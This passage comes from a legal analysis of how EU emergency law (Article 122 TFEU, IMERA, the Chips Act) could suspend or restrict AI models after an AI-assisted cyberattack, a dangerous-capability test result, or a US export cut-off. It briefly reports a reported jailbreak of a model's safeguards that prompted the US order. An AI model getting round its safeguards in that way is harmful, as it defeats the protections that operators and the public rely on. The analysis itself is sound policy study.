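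Many companies fail to show irreparable harm, because the courts generally hold that damages can make up for lost money later. ExxonMobil, for example, failed to get interim measures in a separate dispute about carbon permits, according to MLex's *ExxonMobil fails to win temporary ETS concessions*. A large AI company with customers worldwide would probably fail too. A European start-up with one product might succeed if it could prove that a suspension would bankrupt it. Even then, the president would have to weigh the company's survival against the danger of another attack on the power grid, and few judges would want to take that risk after a quick hearing.

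So an AI suspension would most likely stay in force until it expired, even if it was legally flawed. The threat of a lawsuit would still influence how the Council drafted it, and a judgment would settle what the Council could do next time. The company could also claim damages afterwards, but the Court awards them only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which is difficult to prove when the Council has wide discretion.

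### How closely the Court would look

The courts give the Council wide discretion in emergencies. In *Balkan-Import*, the Court of Justice accepted that the Council had to act at once in a changing and fairly unpredictable situation, and could therefore make an overall assessment of the advantages and disadvantages. The General Court repeated this in the Swedish case. If the Council suspended an AI model in response to an attack, a court would normally intervene only if the Council had made an obvious mistake, clearly exceeded its discretion or misused its powers. It would not decide whether suspension was the best response.

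The Court decides for itself whether a measure has the correct legal basis, looking at the measure's aim and content. This overlaps with its more deferential review of the Council's economic judgements. The Court would not defer to the Council on whether Article 122 requires severe economic difficulties, because that is a question of law. But it would probably defer on whether the difficulties in a particular crisis are severe enough, because that involves economic judgement.

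The Court's deference to the Council also has limits on questions of fact. In 2006 the Court annulled new EU subsidy rules for cotton because the Council could not show that it had considered labour costs or the effect on cotton processors. The Council had wide discretion in that field too. The Court could likewise annul an AI suspension based on a few worrying test results if the Council had not considered how many hospitals and banks depended on the model.

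Secret evidence would be another weak point. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court required the EU to substantiate at least one of its reasons for listing a man as a suspected supporter of terrorism, even where the evidence was confidential. That case concerned an individual's assets, so the Court might not apply the same standard to a general rule about AI. But it could well apply it if the Council singled out one company's model, and the Council would then need evidence from intelligence services or testers that it was willing to show to judges.

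### Speed against democratic control

The usual defence of Article 122 is that Parliament is too slow for a crisis. Governments can meet at short notice, each answers to a national parliament, and the courts can correct mistakes later. This argument is strong when attackers are already using an AI service, because a delay of a few days could let them break into more power companies.

Article 122 measures are not always adopted as quickly as the argument suggests. SAFE took 69 days from proposal to adoption and the permit regulation took 43, whereas Parliament and the Council redirected EU funds to the pandemic response in 17 days in 2020. Other Article 122 measures, including the ban on moving Russian assets, have been much quicker. But if the Council needs six weeks or more, Parliament has time to vote, and leaving it out needs a justification other than speed.

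Critics mainly worry that the use of emergency law will become routine. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes SAFE as continuing a trend that began in the pandemic and grew stronger in the energy crisis. Chamon (2023) describes a "paradigm shift" in which the EU indirectly pursues an economic policy through crisis measures. The S&D Group, the centre-left group in Parliament, defended the SAFE lawsuit by arguing that "power must remain accountable". The Swedish judgment strengthened this objection somewhat. If the Council is doing a legislature's work when it uses Article 122, it is harder to explain why Parliament, the elected half of the EU's legislature, should have no say.

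For AI, the objection that Parliament has no vote under Article 122 is weakest in the first days of an attack and becomes stronger with every extension. An order that cuts off a service used by millions of people affects their work and their access to information, and a public debate might reveal harms that ministers had overlooked. Court review is a poor substitute if the judgment comes years after the suspension has ended. A sensible compromise would let the Council act alone for a few weeks and require Parliament's consent for anything longer, but Article 122 does not provide for this.

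Parliament has asked for changes several times. In a July 2023 resolution on the pandemic, it complained that the executive had had "the upper hand" and called on the Commission and the Council to use Article 122 less. It also wanted to revise the agreement between the three institutions on how they make law, so that it could propose emergency legislation itself. Such an agreement could guarantee Parliament information and a hearing before the Council votes, but not a binding vote on Article 122 measures, because the institutions may not change the treaty's procedures by agreement.

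Giving Parliament a vote would require a new treaty clause. In November 2023 Parliament proposed a general emergency clause, among many other treaty amendments. Parliament and the Council would together declare an emergency, give the Commission extraordinary powers, and set the scope and duration of those powers. Such a clause could replace Article 122 for most purposes, and it would suit an AI emergency better because it would not require an economic situation. But every member state would have to ratify it, including those whose governments like deciding under Article 122 without Parliament.

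## What counts as a crisis under IMERA

IMERA requires a crisis, which it defines by the effects on the single market, whereas Article 122 requires an economic situation. IMERA's definition is far more detailed than anything in Article 122. The detail matters because the Council activates IMERA through an implementing act, which a court could annul if the event did not meet the definition, however serious it was.

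Governments had until 29 May 2026, when the regulation began to apply, to set up the liaison offices and contact points it requires.

### The definition, element by element

Under Article 3(1) of the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a crisis is an event that meets all of these conditions:

- It is "exceptional, unexpected and sudden".
- It is natural or man-made, and "of extraordinary nature and scale".
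- It takes place inside or outside the EU.
- It "has or may have a severe negative impact" on the functioning of the single market.
- It disrupts the free movement of goods, services and persons, or the single market's supply chains.

Parliament and the Council seem to have meant that an event can be "unexpected" even if experts had warned about events of that kind, which a literal reading would exclude. They wrote in the preamble that exceptional and sudden events are by implication "reasonably unexpected", and forest fires are one of their examples. Southern Europe has forest fires every summer, so the word can't mean that nobody foresaw this kind of event. It presumably refers to the time, place or size of a particular one. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could therefore be unexpected in this sense, even though experts have been warning about such attacks for years.

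The requirement that a crisis be "sudden" is stricter. The gradual displacement of office workers, which might justify action under Chamon's reading of Article 122, would not be a crisis under IMERA, however great the total damage. A slow development can still end in a sudden event, for instance if one AI provider gradually wins most of Europe's hospitals as customers and then suddenly goes bankrupt.

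Under the last two conditions, the event must already be disrupting trade or supply, but its severe impact may still be to come. A danger that has not yet caused such disruption is therefore only the threat of a crisis, for which IMERA has a separate mode.

An event probably needs to disrupt only one of the three categories in the phrase "goods, services and persons", because Article 17, on activating emergency mode, refers to obstacles for "goods, services or persons". IMERA covers services as fully as goods, so an online AI service clearly falls within it.

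### Vigilance mode and emergency mode

When deciding whether a threat justifies vigilance mode, the Commission and the Council have to consider how much time is left before it becomes an emergency, how many companies the crisis would affect and how important they are, which essential goods and services are at risk, and how large an area is involved.

Emergency mode requires a severe disruption that has already begun. A supply-chain disruption counts only if member states have responded with divergent national measures or are likely to. A shortage that hit all 27 member states equally, and that they all handled the same way, would not qualify. This is probably because IMERA rests mainly on Article 114, the single-market article, and a shortage becomes a single-market problem only once governments start competing for what is left, as they did for masks in 2020.

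| | Vigilance mode | Emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Threat of a crisis that could become an emergency within six months | Severe disruption of free movement, or of supply chains where national measures diverge or probably will |
| Evidence | No standard stated | "Concrete and reliable evidence" |
| What the Council lists | Goods and services of critical importance | Crisis-relevant goods and services, where needed |
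| Longest activation | Six months | Six months |
| Extension | Up to six months at a time | Up to six months at a time |
| Immediate effect | National authorities monitor supply chains | Limits on national restrictions; the Commission may take further measures |

Before activating emergency mode, the Commission and the Council must establish that the crisis creates an obstacle to free movement that affects at least one vital sector of society or the economy. If the crisis disrupts supply chains, they must also assess whether customers can find substitutes. The regulation lists indicators for them to consider, such as the number of serious incidents governments have reported, the number of people who rely on the affected sector, and whether companies have failed to solve the problem themselves within a reasonable time.

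Each member state has a central liaison office, which must promptly alert the Commission and the other member states to incidents that could significantly disrupt the single market. The Commission then consults the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, which consists of one representative from each member state and one from the Commission, who chairs it. The Board only advises, but the Commission must take "the utmost account" of its opinions.

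If the Commission considers the conditions met, it must propose activation. The Council, voting by qualified majority, may accept or refuse. The Council can activate emergency mode without first activating vigilance mode, which would save time after an attack. However, the rules on activation set no deadline for the Board, the Commission or the Council.

Implementing powers usually go to the Commission, but Parliament and the Council gave the power to activate either mode to national governments because of the "potential far-reaching consequences" of activation. Parliament has no vote on activation, but it has a permanent observer on the Board and must be told of any proposed or adopted activation as soon as possible.

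IMERA sets no limit on the number of extensions, but each one requires the original reasons for activation to remain valid. If trade had returned to normal after an attack, the Council could not extend emergency mode just because the AI model the attackers had used was still dangerous.

### What the regulation leaves out

IMERA does not apply to these goods and services:

- medicines, medical devices and certain other medical supplies
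- semiconductors
- energy products and electricity
- financial services, including banking, insurance and payments
- defence-related products

Medical products are only partly excluded, because the emergency rules on free movement still cover them. The other four groups have no such exception. Some of the excluded goods have crisis rules in other laws, such as the Chips Act of 2023, which has a crisis stage for semiconductor shortages.

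Because the regulation excludes semiconductors and energy, the Council could not put AI chips or electricity on a list of essential goods, which is the first step towards most of the regulation's stronger measures. It seems reasonable to read the semiconductor exclusion as covering only the chip itself, which would leave finished servers and rented computing capacity within the regulation. But this would not help anyone who wanted to slow AI down, because the Council lists goods and services so that Europe can get enough of them. Listing computing capacity would be a way of keeping data centres running.

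The other two exclusions affect AI less. A system built for an army is probably a defence-related product, but a general-purpose model that soldiers also use probably is not. An AI service that a bank buys to write software is probably not a financial service, but one that approves payments might be.

### An attack on power and payments

Although IMERA's preamble names large-scale cyberattacks, the act does not apply to electricity or payments, which the attackers have hit in the cyberattack case. The Council could not declare an emergency merely because one country could no longer import electricity from another, or because banks could not settle transfers across a border.

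The attack could still qualify as a crisis through its effects on other sectors. The exclusions concern products, while a crisis is an event, and an event in an excluded sector can disrupt trade in goods that the regulation covers. Without electricity, ports can't unload containers and refrigerated food spoils in warehouses. If wholesalers can't pay suppliers in other countries, deliveries stop. The preamble names large-scale cyberattacks, and Parliament and the Council can hardly have meant to leave out the most damaging ones.

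An opponent of activation could reply that a blackout stops domestic and cross-border trade alike, so it is not specifically an obstacle to free movement. This objection is fairly strong if the outage stays inside one country, but much weaker if it closes a port like Rotterdam, which handles goods for much of the continent. Duration matters too. The blackout of April 2025, which was not a cyberattack, cut off nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, but power was back within about a day, and the Board might not even have met by then.

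The disruption would be enough to activate IMERA, whereas a suspension under Article 122 would require evidence that the attackers depended on a particular AI service. But activating IMERA would not restrict the model. The Council would list what the affected countries were short of, such as transformers, network equipment and backup generators. It could not list diesel for the generators, because diesel is an energy product.

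### A warning before any damage

In the warning case, where a test has revealed a model's dangerous abilities but nothing else has happened, it is hard even to identify the event. The model may have been on sale for months, and its abilities did not change when someone discovered them. The discovery could be sudden and unexpected, but a test report does not disrupt free movement or supply chains, so emergency mode is unavailable.

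Vigilance mode is more promising, because it deals with the threat of a crisis. The sudden event would then be the catastrophe that the evidence points to. That catastrophe must still count as unexpected after a credible warning. Otherwise, better evidence would weaken the legal case, and vigilance mode would be useless because foreseeing a crisis would disqualify it. The six-month limit is a more serious problem, because testers may be able to show that a model could help someone cause a disaster without knowing when it would happen. The Council could answer that the threat only needs the "potential" to escalate in that time, and that a model anyone can use today has that potential.

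A warning about the payment system is a better basis for action under Article 122 than one about a deadly pathogen, but under IMERA the pathogen warning is probably the stronger of the two. IMERA excludes payments, so the Council would have to show how their failure would affect other trade. A pathogen could cause another pandemic in which governments close their borders to one another, the kind of crisis that led to IMERA.

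But vigilance mode would not stop the model. National authorities would monitor supplies of the goods and services the Council had listed as critically important, which in practice means those Europe needs in order to function. The dangerous model would be on that list only if Europe could not do without it.

Emergency mode might become available after all if the warning led some member states to ban the model and enough companies in vital sectors depended on it to sell their services across borders. The Council would then be treating the bans as part of the crisis.

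### The American order of June 2026

The cut-off case has a real precedent. On Friday 12 June 2026, two weeks after IMERA started to apply, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Fable 5 was on general sale, and ENISA later tested the other model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

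Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what is known about its wording comes from Anthropic. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that evidence.

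The restriction lasted 18 days. In late June the US government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reports. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had accepted conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

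The EU's response was diplomatic. On 14 June the Commission said it was assessing the practical implications and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for the quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Some national politicians were blunter. The French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight, according to an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

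### Whether a cut-off would count as a crisis

The June order fits the first part of the definition very closely. It was man-made, sudden and, at least to European customers, unexpected. Bloomberg called it "unprecedented", which is good evidence that it was exceptional. The order came from Washington, but the definition also covers events outside the EU.

The US export order does not meet IMERA's test for disruption. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued at the time that, apart from some work in cyberdefence, most tasks in the European economy did not need Anthropic's best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still available, and open models were only months behind. If customers can switch that easily, the Council can't say the service has no substitute. The order also treated all 27 member states alike, and European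 governments showed no sign of putting up barriers against one another in response. On these facts, emergency mode would have been very hard to justify. Vigilance mode might have been defensible if the Commission had expected Washington to extend the order to the other American providers within six months.

A worse cut-off could meet every condition. Suppose all the leading American models became unavailable at once, and hospitals and grid operators in most member states had built their systems around them. Europe could run open models on its own computing capacity, but it doesn't have enough for everyone. A government with large data centres on its territory then orders the operators to serve domestic customers first. The result would be a severe disruption with too few substitutes, and at least one national measure that makes it worse for neighbouring countries. This closely resembles what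 happened with masks in 2020, which makes the cut-off the best fit for IMERA of the three cases.

The Commission could find out in advance how close Europe is to that situation. It must stress-test the single market at least every two years, and it could use the loss of a major AI provider as the scenario.

The Council does not seem to have activated either mode since 29 May 2026. Activation would take a formal Council act, and there appears to be no press report of one. The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) summarises the internal market ministers' debates on 3 December about industrial policy, public procurement and better regulation, and mentions no activation. The definition of a crisis has therefore probably never been applied in a dispute, about AI or anything else.

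## What IMERA lets the Commission ask of firms: information and priority supply

If the Council activated emergency mode after an AI-assisted attack or the loss of a major AI service, the Commission could ask companies for information, ask them to supply certain goods first, speed up product approvals and make recommendations to governments. It could not order anyone to stop supplying anything. Companies could also decline most of these requests, because Parliament and the Council removed much of the compulsion from the original proposal.

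### Two decisions before the Commission can act

Under Article 26 of IMERA, the Commission can ask firms for information or priority supply only when emergency mode is active and the Council has listed the crisis-relevant goods and services. The Commission must also specify which listed items each measure covers. If the Council lists only backup generators and network equipment, the Commission can't use these powers for anything else. The preamble calls this "two-tier activation" and adds that the Commission should step in only if companies have failed to solve the problem voluntarily within a reasonable time.

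The Commission normally has to put its implementing acts to a committee of national officials, which can reject a draft by qualified majority. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt information requests and faster product approvals immediately. It can't do this for priority-rated requests, so even a willing manufacturer has to wait for the committee before it gets any legal protection. All these measures lapse when emergency mode ends.

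### From invitation to individual decision

The Commission may question companies only if there is a severe shortage of a listed item, or an imminent threat of one. It must also have no other way of getting the information. Article 27 then sets out three steps:

1. The Commission invites companies in the supply chain to answer voluntarily by a set date.
2. If they don't answer, or the answers are insufficient, the Commission may adopt an implementing act that identifies the companies concerned, the information it wants and why it needs it.
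3. It sends each company an individual decision with a deadline of at most 20 working days. The company can ask for one extension, and can challenge the decision in court.

Even at the third step, a company may explain why it cannot answer. It may refuse if handling the request could significantly disrupt its operations, and the Commission must keep the refusal confidential. The preamble mentions other acceptable reasons, such as the risk of breaching a confidentiality agreement governed by foreign law. That reason could apply to a European cloud provider that hosts models for an American developer.

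The regulation contains no fine for a company that ignores the decision. *Law of duty*, a 2025 policy brief from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, describes compliance as "strictly voluntary". That is right in practice but slightly overstated, since a company owes the Commission at least an explanation.

The Commission may ask about only three subjects:

- production capacity for crisis-relevant goods, and existing stocks of them
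- expected output of those goods over the next three months
- disruptions or shortages in the supply chains of crisis-relevant goods or services

### Questions for a cloud provider

In the severe version of the cut-off case, Europe runs short of computing capacity. The Council lists rented AI computing capacity as a crisis-relevant service and finished servers as crisis-relevant goods, on the view that IMERA excludes only the chips inside the servers. The Commission then writes to a European cloud provider.

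| Question | Lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Has a supplier delayed or cancelled your server deliveries? | Yes | This is a disruption in the supply of a listed good |
| How much demand for AI computing can you not meet? | Yes | This is a shortage of a listed service |
| How many servers will the factories you contract with produce in the next three months? | Yes | This is the expected output of a listed good |
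| How much AI computing capacity do you have, and how much is unused? | Arguable | Questions about capacity may cover only goods, but the answer helps to measure a shortage |
| How many spare AI chips do you have in stock? | No | IMERA excludes semiconductors |
| What have tests shown about the dangers of the models you host? | No | The answer would not help to increase supply |

The Commission would probably be most interested in the question about computing capacity. Article 27 lets it ask about the capacity to produce goods, but a data centre uses servers rather than producing them, and renting out computing time is a service. The Commission could reply that nobody can describe a shortage without knowing how much capacity exists. That should justify asking for a total figure, though perhaps not for a detailed inventory of the provider's hardware.

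The Commission cannot use this article to ask firms about a model's dangers, for two reasons. Such questions fall outside the three permitted subjects, and the information must be "strictly necessary" for deciding whether faster product approvals, recommendations to governments or joint purchasing would reduce a shortage. (The article oddly leaves out priority-rated requests.) A test showing that a model can design a pathogen would not help the Commission decide whether any of these measures would work.

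One small exception is that the Commission can ask a provider that has withdrawn a model from service why it did so and when the model will return, since the withdrawal is itself a disruption. An honest answer might reveal that the provider was alarmed by its own test results. But Article 43 allows the Commission to use the answer only for the purpose for which it asked, so it could not simply treat the answer as evidence for restricting the model.

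To investigate the danger itself, the Commission would have to use its powers under the AI Act to demand information. It should still be able to use them in emergency mode. According to IMERA's preamble, its rules on information requests replace those in other EU laws only where both have the same purpose, and checking whether a model is safe is a different purpose from measuring a shortage.

### Priority-rated requests

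If a shortage is severe and persistent, and nothing else in the regulation can fix it, Article 29 lets the Commission ask a company established in the EU to produce or supply listed goods ahead of its other orders. The Commission must first consult the government of the country where the company is based. It also needs solid data showing that the request is indispensable for keeping vital parts of society or the economy running. It must tell the company explicitly that it is free to refuse, and the company doesn't have to give a reason.

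If the company accepts, the Commission adopts an implementing act that sets the quantity, the deadline and who will receive the goods. The price must be fair and take account of what the company loses by postponing other work. The request takes precedence over the company's earlier commitments to supply the same goods, and customers who have to wait cannot claim damages if a member state's law governs their contracts. The company has no such protection under contracts governed by other countries' laws, so a server manufacturer that supplies a large customer under New York law would have a good reason to refuse.

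The Commission can fine a company only if it has expressly accepted a request and then fails to comply with it, intentionally or through gross negligence. The maximum fine is €100,000, or €25,000 for small and medium-sized companies. The company also loses its protection against claims from the customers it kept waiting, which could cost it far more than the fine.

Article 29 covers goods but not services. The Commission could ask a manufacturer to deliver servers to hospitals first, but could not use this article to ask a cloud provider to give hospitals priority on servers already running. This makes the power not very helpful in the cut-off case, because a provider could reassign existing capacity within hours, while new servers may take months to arrive.

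### Product approvals and recommendations to governments

Article 28 lets the Commission activate emergency procedures in 16 EU product laws, which cover goods such as machinery, lifts, radio equipment and protective clothing. Testing bodies then deal with crisis-relevant goods first. If the tests take too long, a national authority can allow a product onto its own market before testing is complete, provided the product meets the safety requirements. After a cyberattack, this could help replacement network equipment reach the affected countries sooner. The AI Act is not one of the 16 laws, so Article 28 would not change how quickly AI systems are approved.

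Articles 34 and 35 do cover services, but they only allow the Commission to make recommendations to governments. If a country reported a shortage of computing capacity, the Commission could recommend that other countries share theirs. It could also recommend expanding capacity, which for AI would mean building more data centres, or issuing permits faster, including environmental permits.

### Whether priority for some could restrict others

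These powers all serve to increase supply, so anyone who wanted to use them against AI would need an indirect argument. During a shortage, the Commission could try to direct new servers to hospitals and electricity companies, which would leave fewer for the developers of the most dangerous models.

This could happen to some extent. A manufacturer that accepted a priority-rated request could lawfully postpone an AI company's order, which might delay the company's next data centre by months. Governments could have a larger effect through procurement. Under IMERA, two or more of them can ask the Commission to buy or rent listed goods and services on their behalf. If they rented most of Europe's spare computing capacity for public services, AI developers who needed more would have to look elsewhere.

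Displacement might slow the growth of AI during a shortage, but it would not suspend a dangerous model that was already running, because the AI company would keep the servers it already had. The company could also rent capacity outside the EU. The Commission would need a real shortage to justify a request and a manufacturer willing to accept it. It would also have to choose the beneficiaries without discrimination. If it chose hospitals mainly to deprive a particular AI developer of servers, the developer could argue in court that the Commission had misused its powers.

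Companies could restrict AI more directly if they agreed to do so. Article 10 requires the Commission to encourage "voluntary crisis protocols", in which companies decide in advance what each will do once emergency mode begins. AI providers could promise to reserve capacity for hospitals during a shortage, or to limit certain functions of their models during an attack. The regulation contains no penalty for breaking such a promise, and competition law would still limit what rival companies could agree. But a protocol could take effect quickly and cover services, which priority-rated requests cannot.

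### The stronger powers proposed in 2022

The Commission originally wanted more authority over companies. Its 2022 proposal for a "Single Market emergency instrument", reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, would have let the Commission itself list the crisis-relevant goods and services. The Commission could also have required companies to answer its questions unless they had a valid reason not to, and fined them up to €200,000 if they gave a false answer, or none, deliberately or through gross negligence.

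The Commission could also have requested a broader range of information, including any "other information necessary for assessing the nature or magnitude" of a disruption or shortage. That wording would clearly have covered the cloud provider's total computing capacity. After an AI-assisted cyberattack on the supply of listed goods, the Commission might even have asked how the attackers had used a model, to assess the nature of the disruption.

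Under the proposal, a company could decline a priority order if it explained within ten days why complying was impossible or inappropriate, for instance because it lacked the capacity. This was somewhat milder than the description in *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* (Somssich, 2025), which presents the orders as instructions that did not require a company's consent. The Commission could publish a company's explanation for declining, so a company with a weak excuse would have risked its reputation. Companies that accepted an order and then failed to carry it out would have faced daily fines based on their turnover.

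The proposal attracted sharp criticism, and Parliament and the Council reached a compromise on 1 February 2024, according to the Norwegian EU law database Europalov. The final regulation turned the orders into requests and dropped the fines for not answering questions. It also omitted a power to make a government stockpile important goods in exceptional cases. The priority orders would have been of limited use for AI anyway, because they too would have covered only goods, and the proposal already excluded semiconductors.

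Moberg writes in *Internal Market Emergency* that the final regulation gives the Commission "quite far-reaching powers", but the article is mainly about the definition of an emergency and the balance of power between the EU and its member states. It does not cover the rules on information and priority-rated requests. IMERA's rules are much stricter for governments than for companies.

### Compulsory orders for chips

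The European Union's *Chips Act* (2023), which is still in force, does include compulsory priority orders in its crisis stage. In June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with the Chips Act 2.0. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, finds that the crisis powers would stay largely the same but apply to more companies.

| | IMERA | 2022 proposal | Chips Act 2.0 proposal |
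|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company have to answer questions? | It must answer or explain why it can't | Yes, unless it has a valid reason | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not answering properly | None | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Does it have to accept a priority order? | No | It must accept or explain | Yes, if it belongs to certain groups |
| Maximum penalty for breaking an order | €100,000, only after acceptance | 1% of daily turnover per working day, only after acceptance | 1.5% of daily turnover per working day |

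Under the new proposal, the Commission could give binding orders for chips to companies with a special status under the Act, such as those bringing a new kind of chip production to the EU, and to companies that agreed to take such orders in return for public money. It would have to hear the company first, and could not demand anything technically impossible or ruinous. The chips would go to critical sectors such as energy, banking and health, and Freshfields notes that "ordinary" customers would have to wait.

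The displacement argument is stronger here than under IMERA, because the manufacturer has no choice. If a chip shortage prevented hospitals from repairing essential equipment, an AI company could lose its place in the queue. But European factories make hardly any of the chips that AI companies need. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes the EU as "almost entirely dependent" on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. The Commission hopes for a European factory that could make AI chips, but expects pilot production only between 2030 and 2033.

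AI companies might even benefit from the orders, because the list of critical sectors includes digital infrastructure. A cloud provider with AI data centres could argue that it should receive chips before car manufacturers do. The proposal could still change. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) records that the proposal went to Parliament's industry committee, and Freshfields expects debate about how many companies it would cover.

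### A European version of the Defense Production Act

ECFR proposes giving the EU similar powers over the whole economy through an "EU Preparedness Act". Its model is the US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president allocate scarce materials, demand information about production and make companies fulfil government contracts first. ECFR describes IMERA's priority-rated requests, by contrast, as "requests, not commands". The new act could amend IMERA to let the EU use its strongest powers before a crisis is fully under way. In March 2025 the Commission said it would assess whether a preparedness law was needed and feasible.

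ECFR focuses mainly on war and defence production, but the American law has also been applied to AI. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A European law with an equally broad power to demand information could allow the questions about a model's dangers that IMERA excludes.

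A power to allocate scarce resources, if it covered services, could also make rationing compulsory in the cut-off case, but it would not let the EU suspend a dangerous model when there was no shortage.

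## What stays with the member states: security, economic policy and enforcement

A Council regulation under Article 122 could bind an AI company in all 27 member states, but it would not cover everything that governments do with AI. National officials would have to carry out much of the regulation. A government might also want to go further than the EU and ban a model that the rest of Europe keeps using.

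### National security, economic policy and subsidiarity

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's other founding treaty, makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Parliament and the Council repeated this in Article 2(6) of IMERA and added that the regulation leaves governments free to maintain law and order.

Governments have often argued that EU law does not apply to anything they do for national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French rules that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and locations. It held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU privacy law covered the companies, so the duties France imposed on them had to comply with it. That law would not have applied if the intelligence services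 had collected the data without involving the companies. The Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) indicates that a state facing a serious threat to its national security may still order such storage for a limited time.

Economic policy also remains national. Under Articles 2(3) and 5 TFEU, the EU may coordinate the member states' economic policies but not determine them. Maastricht University's *Constitutional challenges of tackling the energy crisis at the EU level* asks how intensively the EU can use Article 122 before it undermines that rule. Article 122 must allow more than coordination, since it lets the Council "decide" on measures. But limiting how many office jobs companies may automate, or how much computing capacity each country may build, is very different from suspending an AI model for two months to end an attack. Such limits are choices about employment and growth, which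 belong to national governments and parliaments.

The line isn't always clear, because crisis measures usually affect economic policy. Chamon suggests in *The rise of Article 122 TFEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that such effects may be acceptable if they are necessary for the crisis response to work. An order rationing AI services could therefore put hospitals ahead of advertising agencies, even though this would favour one part of the economy over another.

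Under the principle of subsidiarity, where the EU shares a power with the member states, it should act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Cinnirella finds the same idea in the EU's emergency powers, which are meant for crises that a state cannot handle alone. EU restrictions on a hosted AI model would pass this test easily, because people in a country that has banned the model can often connect through another. An EU ban on using AI to run electricity grids would be harder to justify for Cyprus, whose grid is not connected to any other member state's. But the Court seems never to have annulled an EU measure for breaching subsidiarity, so an objection on this ground would probably matter more in the Council than in court.

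### Armies, intelligence services and police during an EU-wide halt

An army that runs an AI model on its own servers could almost certainly keep using it during an EU-wide halt. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council would probably copy that exemption into an emergency regulation.

If it did not, a dispute would arise over a model hosted by a private company. The provider would have to cut off all its European customers, including any intelligence service among them. The service's government could not restore access just by citing Article 4(2), because the order would regulate a private company's business, much as EU privacy law did in the French case. The government would have to show why its security required an exception.

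Austria failed to do this in 2018, after giving one company the contracts for printing passports and other sensitive documents without inviting competing bids. The Court accepted that the documents needed protection but found that Austria could have protected them within the EU's procurement rules. An intelligence service using the suspended model to track the attackers would have a better case than one using it to translate newspapers.

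Member states have a weaker claim over policing than over national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court reserved the term "national security" for threats that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. Ordinary crime does not qualify, even when it is serious. Article 72 TFEU protects the states' responsibility for law and order and internal security, but it limits only the part of the treaty on borders, asylum, justice and policing, which does not include Article 122.

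Even within that part of the treaty, Article 72 is not a general exemption. De Verdelhan (2024) describes it mainly as a reminder that EU lawmakers must leave governments genuinely able to keep order, though it might in theory justify departures from EU law in exceptional circumstances. The Court has been unsympathetic so far. When Hungary relied on Article 72 to defend special asylum procedures during what it called a migration crisis, the Court answered that EU asylum law already contained exceptions for such situations (Bellenghi, *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the Court of Justice*). So a police force that used a suspended chatbot to search seized phones would probably have to stop, unless the Council had exempted it.

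The distinction between national security and other work would be hard to apply in the cyberattack case, because many of the people defending the power grid work for private electricity companies. A government could not make them an intelligence service by decree, so the Council would need to exempt them by name or by function, as the US government did for a few American cybersecurity firms in June 2026.

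### Whether one state could halt AI alone

Italy has already done something close to this. In spring 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority was using its powers under EU data protection law, so Italy was not departing from EU law. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so the Irish authority now normally takes the lead. Authorities elsewhere can still act alone in urgent cases, for up to three months. But they can do so only to protect personal data, so this power may not cover a model that is very good at hacking power companies but handles its users' data lawfully.

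A government would have less freedom to ban AI for reasons of public safety. According to the AI Act's preamble, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act authorises it, so a government would have to use the Act's own safeguard procedures. EU law also normally leaves the supervision of an online company to the country where it is based, often Ireland. The Court confirmed in 2023 that other member states may depart from this rule for a particular service, but not through general rules for a whole category of services.

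The Court has also refused to let governments add emergency exceptions to EU laws that already cover the subject. During the pandemic, France let travel companies offer customers vouchers instead of the refunds that an EU directive guaranteed. The Court ruled that the directive already dealt with extraordinary circumstances, so the pandemic could not justify a further exception. Bellenghi finds the same reasoning in cases about pesticides, asylum and border controls. An exception may still be possible for a disaster that lawmakers clearly did not consider. But the AI Act mentions large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, so a government would struggle to argue that lawmakers had not considered those.

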